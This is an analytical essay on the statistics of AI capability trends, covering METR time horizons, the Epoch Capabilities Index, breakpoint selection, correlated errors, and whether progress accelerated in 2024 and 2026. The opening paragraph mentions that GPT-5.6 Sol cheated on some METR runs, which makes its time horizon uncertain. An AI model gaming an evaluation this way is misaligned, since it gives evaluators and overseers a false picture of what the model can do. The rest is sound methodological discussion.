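How much a missing model affects a chart of records depends on whether it would have set one. Opus 4.7's absence probably changes little, because it trailed Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 Sol's absence is more serious, because its time horizon depends so heavily on how METR counts the runs in which it cheated that the results don't show whether it set a record.

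## Why can two models not establish a trend, and how much do more models help?

A straight line always fits two points exactly, so two models give a slope but can't show how far either one lies from the trend or whether the trend is straight. More models provide that information. They also make the slope more precise, by an amount that depends mainly on how long a period they span.

### A perfect fit that tests nothing

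A straight line has two unknowns, its level and its slope, so it can fit two results exactly. Two results therefore can't show how much models scatter around the line, and without an estimate of that scatter an analyst can't calculate a confidence interval for the slope. A third model can miss the line, and the size of the miss gives a first estimate. Estimates from only a few models are poor, so the interval has to be wider. The 95% interval for the slope extends 12.7 standard errors each way with three models, 4.3 with four and 2.4 with eight, compared with 1.96 if the scatter is already known.

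A close fit to a handful of models means little for the same reason. When Ho and colleagues tried to predict time horizons from benchmark results, FrontierMath scores alone explained 97% of the variation, while their combined index explained 85%. But only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and Ho and colleagues warn that high correlations are much easier to get with so few models.

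Curves with more parameters can fit the data better. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's data with an S-shaped curve that levels off in the near future. Its error is smaller than that of METR's exponential trend, but the paper acknowledges that the comparison isn't rigorous because the S-shaped curve has more parameters. The paper also measures the error on the same models it used to fit the curve, and it assumes that progress will level off unless there are major breakthroughs.

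### The argument about o3

In spring 2025, users of the forum LessWrong argued over how much one new model should change their view of METR's trend. METR had estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. OpenAI then released o3, which had a horizon of about an hour and a half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released 51 days earlier, had a horizon of one hour. A critic calculated that horizons growing at that pace would quadruple in seven months instead of doubling.

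The critic then imagined that METR had tested o3 in December 2024, when OpenAI first announced it. OpenAI had announced o1 98 days earlier, and that model had a horizon of about 40 minutes. A trend through these two models would have implied growth of more than fivefold in seven months, and a horizon of about 4.6 hours by early May. No public model had a horizon near that, so progress would have looked far behind schedule. The critic concluded that METR's trend was of little use if an accident of timing could turn "faster than expected" into "slower than expected".

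One defender replied that extrapolating from the last two points goes wrong when one is an outlier, and that the solution is to use more points. The defender considered the trend solid only over several releases and unable to predict the timing of any one release to within six months, so o3 should not change anyone's view much in either direction. A METR researcher listed reasons why a single result could be off by a couple of months or a factor of two. A company might change its release schedule or overfit to the tasks, or its model might work badly with METR's harness. A company barely at the frontier might also release a slightly better model just before the leader releases a much better one. The researcher preferred to treat each model as evidence about the trend over the past year or two.

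The critic reasonably replied that the earlier models lay almost exactly on METR's line and the first new frontier model missed it, as happens when a line fits old data too closely. But the critic later withdrew part of this argument because, without GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), the doubling time was about 130 days and o3 was roughly on trend. Including those two models therefore mattered more than o3 did.

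METR's later measurements show that the two-model calculation was unreliable. The original horizons give a doubling time of 87 days. The enlarged suite of January 2026 gives horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 121 minutes for o3, which imply a doubling time of 51 days. If the errors in those two horizons are independent, the 95% interval runs from 24 days to no growth. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors narrows the interval to between 28 days and about eight months, which still includes both sides' preferred doubling times.

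### How precise is a slope?

Suppose each model's score lies off the trend by a random amount with standard deviation *s*. This covers both the model's own departure from the trend and measurement error. If the errors of two models are independent, the difference between their scores has variance 2*s*². Dividing the difference by the time *T* between the releases gives the slope, so the slope has a standard error of

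$$SE_{\text{slope}} = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,s}{T}$$

With a spread of 2 index points and releases two months apart, this is √2 × 2 / (1/6), or 17 points a year. The trend rises only about 14 points a year. Even if two models follow this trend, progress between them could easily appear to have stopped or doubled in speed.

The 2-point spread is an assumption, but a reasonable one for the ECI. Epoch AI's 90% range for a new frontier model in June 2026 was eight points wide, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4. That figure also includes some uncertainty about the trend line.

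For any number of models, the standard error of the fitted slope is

$$SE_{\text{slope}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

where *t* is each model's release date in years and *t̄* is the average date. Each model's contribution grows with the square of its distance from the average date, so a long period helps much more than a large number of models. The table assumes evenly spaced releases and a spread of 2 points.

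| Models | Period | Standard error (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 months | 17.0 |
| 8 | 2 months | 13.0 |
| 2 | 2 years | 1.4 |
| 8 | 2 years | 1.1 |

Adding six models to a two-month period barely improves the estimate of the slope. Adding them to a two-year period doesn't improve it much either, but it lets the analyst estimate the scatter and check whether the trend is straight. However, a slope fitted over a long period describes the average pace, which may differ from the current pace.

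A large error in one model's result also matters less when the models span a long period. METR (2026) argues that it doesn't matter for the trend whether GPT-2's time horizon is half a second or three seconds, a sixfold difference. Even a line through only GPT-2 and o3, released about 74 months apart, gives a doubling time of 5.4 months with the first value and 6.6 months with the second. If two models were released two months apart, a sixfold error in one model's time horizon would make the slope meaningless.

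### Why a change in slope takes longer to detect

Detecting acceleration requires comparing two slopes, and the newer one must be estimated from only the few models released since the change. Suppose the pace doubles from 14 to 28 points a year and a new frontier model appears every month, starting on the day of the change. The last column of the table shows the range that would contain 95% of estimated slope ratios if the analyst knew the old slope exactly.

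| Models since the change | Months elapsed | Standard error of new slope | Range of estimated slope ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 10.7 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| 7 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| 12 | 11 | 2.0 | 1.7 to 2.3 |

If the pace of progress doubled, an analyst could still easily conclude after three months that it had slowed. After six months, the estimate would nearly always show some acceleration. Smaller changes take longer to detect. The analyst would need about 15 monthly models for an 80% chance of detecting a 30% increase in pace, with a 5% false alarm rate.

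An analyst can get an answer sooner by requiring the new line to start where the old one ends. If the old line is known, four models then give a standard error of 6.4 points a year instead of 10.7. But this assumes there was no jump in level. Suppose scores jump once by four points and then keep rising at 14 points a year. Four monthly models that all lie four points above the old line would give the joined line a slope of about 35 points a year, so progress would appear to have sped up two and a half times. Fitting the new line separately gives the correct slope of 14, but with the larger standard error.

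### Can a doubling be detected in three months?

Epoch AI says its method reliably detects a twofold speedup within two to three months. The claim comes from a simulation by Ho and colleagues, who generated capabilities for artificial models along a trend that suddenly steepens. They generated benchmarks of rising difficulty and gave each model scores on a random quarter of them. They then estimated the capabilities from the scores and fitted a line with one bend, estimating the bend's date from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the two slopes exceeded a threshold.

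The paper's simulated data are much more informative than one frontier model a month. The example in its appendix has 600 models over ten years, or five a month, with noise of 0.05 capability units around a trend of 0.55 units a year. That noise equals about 33 days of progress, which on the ECI would be 1.3 points instead of the 2 assumed above. Fifteen such models spread over three months would give a slope with a standard error of about 4.6 points a year, so a doubling of pace would be easy to detect.

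Five releases a month is realistic if every new model counts, but many real models are small, cheap and far below the frontier. In the simulation, every model follows the same trend closely before the acceleration. The detection step focuses on frontier models, but the simulation gives it many more good candidates than the real market does. The printed formula also includes noise before the acceleration but not after it. This may be a misprint, since the text describes noise throughout, but if the simulation did omit the later noise, detection would be even easier.

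In the simulation, raising the noise eightfold, from half the baseline to four times the baseline, made detecting an acceleration take 4.1 times as long on average. By rough interpolation, detection would take three to four and a half months with a spread of 2 to 2.4 points, instead of two to three months. Detection took 27% less time when all models accelerated than when a quarter of them did, and the size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

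False alarms are a bigger problem. When Ho and colleagues ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Epoch AI's announcement doesn't mention this rate. If the pace doubled in one period out of ten and the method caught every case, more than three-quarters of its alarms would still be false. Ho and colleagues are more cautious in the paper than the announcement is. They call the method "fairly *ad hoc*" and sensibly recommend using an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

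### Choosing the breakpoint after seeing the data

False alarms arise partly because analysts choose the breakpoint after seeing the data. An analyst who tries several dates and keeps the one with the strongest acceleration will pick the place where chance departures look most like a bend. In an invented example, eight quarterly releases follow a steady trend of 14 points a year, with chance departures of +1, −2, −2, +1, +2, −2, 0 and +2 points. The analyst fits separate lines before and after each possible break, with at least three models on each side.

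| Break placed after | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third model | 8.0 | 14.0 | 1.75 |
| Fourth model | 14.0 | 14.8 | 1.06 |
| Fifth model | 16.0 | 22.0 | 1.38 |

An analyst who searched for the best break in the series would report an acceleration of 75%, although the underlying pace never changed and a split in the middle, chosen in advance, would show almost no change. The usual confidence interval for that slope ratio would be too narrow because it doesn't account for the search.

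People also tend to look for a break in the trend just after an impressive release. The new model is then likely to be above the underlying trend, and because it is the last point on the line fitted after the break, it has the most effect on that line's slope. A disappointing release can bias the slope downward in the same way.

The estimated ratio can be large even when the evidence for a break is weak. Korenblit, a data science student, fitted METR's data with a bent line and found a break in early 2024, with the slope rising nearly eightfold, from 0.41 to 3.14. But a method that weights competing fits by how well they predict gave the bent line only 64% of the weight against a straight one, and Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win."

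One remedy is to choose the breakpoint based on something other than the scores, such as a known change in training methods. But if the analyst has already seen the chart, it can still influence that choice. Another remedy is to simulate many series without acceleration, run the same search on each, and count how often it finds a ratio at least as large as the one in the real data. This accounts for the search, as long as the simulated noise resembles the real noise.

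### What averaging removes

If the errors of *k* models are independent, their average has a standard error of *s*/√*k*. Five models with a spread of 2 points then have an average error of 0.89 points. But models often share part of their error. Let *r* be the correlation between any two models' errors. Each error then consists of a shared part with variance *rs*² and an individual part with variance (1−*r*)*s*². Averaging leaves the shared part as it is and divides the variance of the individual part by *k*:

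$$\text{variance of the average} = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right]$$

With *s* = 2, *r* = 0.3 and *k* = 5, the variance is 4 × (0.3 + 0.14) = 1.76, and the standard error is 1.33 points.

| Models averaged | Standard error if independent | Standard error with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 1.16 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.10 |

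With this correlation, five models are worth only about 2.3 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than 3.3.

Repeated attempts by one model have the same problem. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data and checked how often a model passed all its attempts at a task or failed all of them. If attempts were independent and success depended only on the model and the task's length, this should have happened for about 60% of model-task pairs, but it happened for 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information about a model's general ability than eight attempts at different tasks.

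### When a shared error changes the slope

These standard errors apply to the average level of a group of models. The standard error of the slope depends on whether the shared error stays the same over time. Suppose we compare the average of five models with the average of five others released a year later, with the same spread and correlation as before. If the shared error is the same in both years, it cancels, and the slope's standard error is 1.06 points a year. If all errors are independent, it is 1.26. If each year's models share an error that is unrelated to the other year's, it is 1.88.

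Models tested on the same task suite can share errors that change as the models improve. On METR's suite, task length hardly affects difficulty for models between two and 30 minutes, so small improvements in this range look like jumps in time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian compared models' chances of success on tasks from 15 seconds to 16 hours long. Between a model with a four-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon, all these chances differed much less than in other horizon jumps of similar size. Testing more models in this range would measure the exaggerated jump more precisely but would not correct it.

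The human times for METR's tasks could have a similar effect. METR says that random errors in these times hardly affect the results. But Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, points out that if METR's estimates for the longer tasks are systematically too long or too short, it could misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. Such errors would affect every model able to do the longer tasks, whichever company made it.

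A common harness produces a shared error if it holds back all recent models in the same way, for example by discarding their earlier reasoning. Training can also produce a shared error if several developers target the same popular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues looked for this effect of training by estimating capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers report and from ones they don't. The reported benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher, or about two and a half months of progress at the average pace. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps that large, so the difference could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't measure whether the gap is growing, which would change the slope.

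The METR researcher in the o3 exchange said that errors such as overfitting and an unsuitable harness average out with more than two models. However, only the part of these errors that differs between models averages out.

### Using several developers' models

Fitting one line to models from several developers reduces errors that one company's models share, such as those from a training method that suits a particular benchmark. Anthropic's slope ratio of 1.7 comes from only one company's models. But mixing companies can bias the slope if they lead at different times. Suppose the first four of eight models over two years come from a company three points behind the frontier, and the last four come from the leader. The fitted line rises 16 points a year, although each company improves by 14.

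The analyst can remove this bias by giving each company its own level and estimating only a common slope. In this example, that doubles the standard error from 1.1 to 2.2 points a year, because the fit can now use only changes within each company. The method works much better if the companies release models throughout the period.

### Combining benchmarks

Using many benchmarks reduces errors that come from the questions in any one of them. Among the 18 individual benchmarks for which Ho and colleagues had enough data, the median explained 62% of the variation in time horizons, much less than their combined index did. But more benchmarks can't average out a real difference between one model and the trend. They also add less information if they resemble one another. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight in the index without adding any new results.

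A combined index can also be unstable when few models have scores on both a new benchmark and the others. In February 2026, a forecaster tried to predict Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon before METR published it. The forecaster added newer benchmarks to Epoch's data, re-estimated the models' capabilities, and related them to the time horizons of eight recent models. Opus 4.6 had scores on only four of the benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles with the highest estimated difficulty of all the benchmarks. Opus 4.6's very high score on ARC-AGI-2 put its predicted horizon far above that of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex.

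Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, including an exceptional one on ARC-AGI-2. Adding this one model to the fit lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.3 Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, even though Opus 4.6 had no new scores, and Gemini took the lead with a predicted horizon of 11 hours. The forecaster had already distrusted the first prediction, partly because developers tend to publish their best results, and had guessed about 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's estimate is about 12 hours, but its interval of 5 to 66 hours is too wide to show how good any of these predictions was.

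### Leaving out one model or one benchmark at a time

A leave-one-out check repeats the fit without each model in turn to show how much the slope depends on any one of them. Suppose eight models released over two years lie on a trend of 14 points a year, except that the last scores four points too high. The fitted slope is 15.2 points a year, and leaving out that model returns it to 14. If the fourth model were four points too high instead, the error would change the slope by less than 0.2. With only two models, released two months apart, the same error in the later one would add 24 points a year to the slope.

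Removing a model can't reveal an error that all the models share, because the error remains in the others. Leaving out tasks or benchmarks is a better test for shared errors. Ho and colleagues repeated their fit 100 times, each time dropping a random selection of benchmarks. The median slope was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. This range is almost as wide as the confidence interval around their main estimate, 0.45 to 0.67. The choice of benchmarks therefore seems to matter about as much as the scatter of models around the line, and the confidence interval alone understates the total uncertainty. Even so, both ranges are well above zero, so they still indicate steady progress.

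### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model gives each AI model its own departure from the trend and estimates the typical size of these departures from all the models together. In its simplest form, the score of model *j* is

$$y_j = a + b\,t_j + u_j + e_j$$

where *u* is the model's own departure, with standard deviation *τ*, and *e* is its measurement error, with standard deviation *σ*. When the fit estimates the slope, it weights each model by 1/(*τ*² + *σ*²).

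If one model has a measurement error of 1 point and another has an error of 4, an analyst who ignored how far models depart from the trend would count the first 16 times as much as the second. If models typically depart from the trend by 2 points, the first counts only four times as much, because even a perfectly measured model may lie off the trend. This weighting is useful for time horizons, where the newest models have the widest intervals. But the analyst needs a fair number of models to estimate *τ*, the typical departure, and with only two would have to assume a value.

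Sharing information between models also helps with other uncertain quantities. METR's success curves predicted best when all models shared one steepness. Nguyen and Fithian went further by estimating each task's difficulty and allowing for families of similar tasks and for correlated attempts. Their method beat METR's common-steepness curve on all 12 measures of prediction, and much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

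*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an analysis on LessWrong, estimates task difficulties, model abilities and the trend in a single step. Assuming exponential growth, the analysis finds a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. But a curve with accelerating growth fits about equally well. Models would reach a 50% chance of success on month-long tasks in September 2028 if growth is exponential, or in November 2027 if it follows the accelerating curve. For tasks that would take a person 125 years, the two forecasts are more than two years apart.

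A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would probably favour exponential growth or something slightly faster. The analyst then added the older models, and the different curves still fitted about equally well, though all fitted poorly around a visible bend in the data. The analyst also warned that the intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human time for each task as exactly known. Adding more AI models would not correct errors in those times, since all the models are tested on the same tasks.

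## Do the results of many models show that progress has accelerated?

Results from many models show fairly clearly that frontier scores began to rise faster in 2024, at least in programming and mathematics. They don't yet show a second acceleration across the industry in 2026, and the best evidence for one comes from a single company, Anthropic.

### The 2024 bend on the Epoch Capabilities Index

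Epoch AI reported that the best score on the ECI grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It selected the 17 record-setting models from 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025, and fitted their scores with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. It tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest total squared error. The slope is 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

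A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one. Epoch therefore compared them with AIC, a score that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The straight line has an AIC of 48.8 and the bent line 43.6, which gives an evidence ratio in favour of the bend of

$$e^{(48.8-43.6)/2} = 13.5$$

BIC, a similar score with a heavier penalty for extra parameters, gives a ratio of 5.7. Both ratios are probably too high, because AIC and BIC count the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, although Epoch searched thousands of dates for it. The standard AIC correction for small samples, which Epoch did not apply, would by itself reduce the AIC ratio from 13.5 to about 4. When Epoch resampled the data many times, the bent line had the better AIC in 90% of the samples and the better BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1.

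The slope before the breakpoint is the weakest part of this result. Only six of the 17 records came before the breakpoint, and four of those date from about three months, from December 2021 to March 2022. Their ECI values have confidence intervals 18 to 33 points wide. A line ending at Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 rises 10 points a year if it starts at the first of the four, DeepMind's Gopher, but only 4 if it starts at the last, GPT-3.5. Both are well below the later slope of 15.5, so the size of the acceleration is much less certain than its direction.

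The date is also a puzzle. Many people attribute the faster pace to reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. That is five months after the breakpoint, and outside its 90% interval of March 2023 to August 2024. Perhaps something else had already sped up, such as the use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in models that don't reason at length. Another possibility is that the breakpoint is too early because Epoch required the two lines to meet. Suppose reasoning models brought a jump in level of *J* points and also raised the slope from *b*₁ to *b*₂. If we extend the new line backwards, it crosses the old one before the jump, by

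$$\frac{J}{b_2-b_1} \text{ years}$$

With Epoch's two slopes, a three-point jump makes the trend lines cross five months earlier. An estimated breakpoint in April is therefore compatible with a change that happened in September.

### METR's doubling times by period

In its original 2025 paper, METR noted that time horizons might have been growing faster since 2024, but it had only six models as evidence. By January 2026, METR had more models and a larger task suite. The table gives its doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

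| Period | Original suite | Enlarged suite | Record-setting models, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 14 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 11 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 9 |

The 14 models in the first row include GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, whose horizons come from the original suite. The nine models in the last row are the 11 models minus the two 2023 versions of GPT-4.

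The pace since 2024 is 2.2 times the average since 2019. The contrast with the years before 2024 is larger, because the average since 2019 includes the recent, faster period. But the estimate for the latest period is based on only nine models, and METR gives no interval for it. On the original suite, the intervals for the first two periods overlap almost entirely, so those figures alone would be weak evidence of a change.

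Mixing the two suites slightly exaggerates the acceleration. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes on the enlarged suite, while the three oldest models kept their old values. This removes about 0.6 of the roughly seven doublings between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If the older models' horizons would have fallen by the same proportion, the early pace was about 9% faster than in the combined data, a difference much too small to explain the whole acceleration. Epoch fitted a bent line to METR's original horizons and found an acceleration of 40% in October 2024, so estimates of the size vary a good deal even for the same benchmark.

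### Which curve predicts later models best?

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a more demanding test, which compared how well eight curves fitted to early results predicted later ones. Epoch used four measures of capability and prepared each in four ways. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index from WeirdML V2, the set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch built the last two with the same kind of logistic formula as the ECI. The mathematics index combines results on individual questions from FrontierMath, practice papers for the AIME competition and other sources.

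| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | *a* + *bt* | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models can have a different level and slope |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a breakpoint | BIC decides whether there is a bend |
| Line with a logarithmic term | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Steady acceleration |
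| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p* | Acceleration at a rate set by *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | The pace itself grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Capability becomes infinite at a finite date |

For each measure, Epoch began with just enough early data to give every curve four or five points. It fitted the curves, predicted all the later results, then added one observation and repeated this. The first training period ended in June 2024 for the ECI and in January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their typical error over the next six months. A curve that bends to follow noise predicts poorly, because the noise doesn't continue.

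Three of the four measures favoured acceleration over a single straight line. The best predictor across those three was the reasoning split, in which reasoning models start from a higher level and improve two to three times as fast as other models. Several smooth accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the test couldn't determine a precise growth rate. Epoch counted a curve among the best if it beat the leader in at least 5% of the trials run with some data removed. It describes this as an approximate technique rather than a formal test.

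The success of the reasoning split involves some hindsight. Epoch drew up its list of curves in 2026, after reasoning models had become standard. These models didn't exist in June 2024, so a forecaster then couldn't have drawn the second line. The smooth curves don't have this problem, so their good results are valuable as separate evidence. Epoch also warns that "reasoning" is a convenient label for several changes that happened within the same few months. Developers used more computation for each answer and more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning.

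For WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. The benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. But Epoch's WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change in slope hard to detect, so the result doesn't show that progress on these problems kept the same pace.

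Epoch found acceleration in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. This makes both fields good targets for reinforcement learning. Epoch says progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### Can a curve without a bend explain the data?

The Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data posted on LessWrong seems to contradict Epoch's result. It found that four shapes fit about equally well: a straight line on the logarithmic scale, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four had a Brier score of 0.067, which is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the result, counted as 0 or 1. In the forecasts, however, the levelling-off curve almost never reaches month-long tasks, while the other three reach them within a few years.

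The two analyses address different questions. The reanalysis mainly used models from 2023 onwards and didn't test a line with a breakpoint. It shows that the data since the bend can't distinguish steady exponential growth from growth that speeds up or levels off, but not that the pace was the same before 2024. Adding older data, as a METR researcher suggested, didn't separate the curves either, but all four fit poorly around the bend, which is, if anything, evidence that a bend exists.

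*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* argues for the levelling-off curve. It fits an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025, and estimates that the inflection point, where growth in minutes per year is fastest, was on 6 June 2025. METR had placed that point far in the future.

Much of this disagreement comes from the scale on which each fit measures errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts the same for every model. The S-curve fit minimises squared errors in minutes, so a 10% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a horizon of 162 minutes, counts 900 times as much as a 10% error for GPT-4, with 5.4 minutes. This makes the S-curve depend almost entirely on the last few models.

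Later results have ruled out this particular curve. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, which here is June 2025. Horizons were around 100 minutes then, which implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. Even the lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is five hours, and that model was released in February 2026.

The paper's second model multiplies one S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning. Its forecast stays close to METR's trend of doubling every seven months until July 2026 and then flattens. From 162 minutes in November 2025, that trend reaches about six hours by July, but the interval for an early Claude Mythos Preview, measured in the spring, begins at 8.5 hours. The forecast was therefore too low even before it was due to flatten.

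The paper's theoretical argument is harder to dismiss. The paper proves that the product of several S-curves with staggered inflection points looks exponential at first and levels off after the last inflection. On a logarithmic chart, the trend can stay straight for years as each new technology takes over from one that is slowing down, then flatten when no new one arrives. Past results can't show whether another breakthrough will come, however many models they include. The paper acknowledges that the data alone can't rule out either exponential growth or a plateau.

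### Does the acceleration depend on the scale?

Nobody knows whether ten points on the ECI represent the same gain in capability at every level, or whether going from one hour to two is as large a step as going from ten to twenty. If the units change size along the scale, steady progress can look like acceleration. Epoch's bend would disappear if each point above about 128, roughly where the frontier stood in April 2024, represented only 54% as much capability as a point below it. Naam similarly complains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the ECI's design reflects exponential growth in capabilities.

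Under the logistic formula, each extra ECI point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. But no single benchmark covers the whole range of ECI scores, so comparing a point at the low end with one at the high end depends on the formula being right.

A better reply is that stretched units would affect every model that passes the same level, whatever its training method. Epoch's table allows a rough check. Among OpenAI's non-reasoning models, GPT-4o scored 128.3 in May 2024 and GPT-4.1 scored 137.4 in April 2025, a gain of about 10 points a year just above the level where the units supposedly change. OpenAI's reasoning models gained about 16 points a year between o1-preview and GPT-5. This suggests that the training method contributed to the faster gain, not just the units of the scale. But the check uses only two models of each kind, and GPT-4o's interval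 is nearly 13 points wide.

The units of ECI matter less for forecasting ECI scores than for claims about causes, such as the claim that research itself has become twice as productive. A forecaster who extended the pre-2024 line to November 2025 would have predicted a score more than 11 points too low, which is an error even if the points don't all represent the same amount of capability.

Small improvements look like jumps when time horizons are between two and 30 minutes. The frontier crossed most of that range between late 2023 and late 2024, around when the trend bends upward. If this explained all of the acceleration, growth should have slowed again once models passed 30 minutes. A line through the four record-setting models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November gives a doubling time of about 120 days, which is slower than METR's 89 days but much faster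 than 196 days. The scale may exaggerate the acceleration, but it probably doesn't account for all of it.

The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems, because both rely heavily on tasks with answers a computer can check. Growing overfitting to such tasks would steepen both trends. The mathematics index uses different questions but has the same weakness. A convincing test would need a long series of results on tasks that are hard to mark automatically, with the same tasks given to models from before and after 2024.

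### Has the pace changed again in 2026?

The public ECI shows no second acceleration through August 2026. Epoch's slope after April 2024 was 15.5 points a year with data to December 2025. Its later trend line for reasoning models, with data to 1 September 2026, rises about 14 points a year. The two fits use different sets of models, so the small drop doesn't show a slowdown. But if the industry's pace had doubled early in 2026, the slope should have increased.

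The most recent results are less clear. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1. That is a gain of 14 or 15 points a year from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same publication that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. The gain from GPT-5 to this model is 19 or 20 points a year.

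The trend line would have reached about 168 by early November, so Fable 5.2 is about six points above it. In June, Epoch's 90% range for a new frontier model extended only four points either way. That makes Fable 5.2 unusual, but an exceptional model, a jump in level and an acceleration would all look like this at first. Epoch has also begun to fit the index with a Bayesian model. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. A change of method can move scores, so analysts should compare old and new models within one edition of the index.

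Time horizons don't settle the question either. In April, Lee wrote that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months could be real or a statistical artefact, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide. That model's time horizon was put at 12 hours in February, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was reported to have one of 40 hours, a working week. That increase would be 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one about every four months, much like the pace of 2025. But the two figures come from different task suites, and the first is very imprecise.

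The strongest evidence for a new acceleration is METR's study of Anthropic, which found a slope ratio of 1.9 since October 2025. METR's overall judgement is less precise than the interval around that ratio. According to thezvi, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR also cautions, according to Infobae, that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look fast by comparison.

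Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them as a way to avoid helping other developers go faster.

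Anthropic's acceleration also may not extend to the whole industry. Naam argues that much of it came from catching up with the frontier, which is consistent with METR's lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd wrote in the spring that Anthropic might be driving the start of an acceleration, but that it was too early to tell. The unreleased models METR has since examined strengthen the case that Anthropic's progress has accelerated. There are still too few public results from models released after any possible breakpoint in 2026 to show whether the industry's has too.

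Some newer data come from actual work rather than benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of the tasks they complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

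Naam instead estimates the length of tasks that agents complete with 80% success. His estimate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Time horizons converted from ECI scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's trend would predict. These results are good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what agents do reliably in real research. They are much weaker evidence about acceleration, because OpenAI's monthly figures begin in 2026 and there is no earlier pace to compare them with.

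## What did the jump of Claude Mythos Preview show?

The evidence for a recent acceleration at Anthropic began with one model, Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, the company published the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. Anthropic estimated there that its models' capability had recently risen 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before. By September, after three more models at or near the record, the company regarded the jump as a single rise in level.

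### How Anthropic measured the bend

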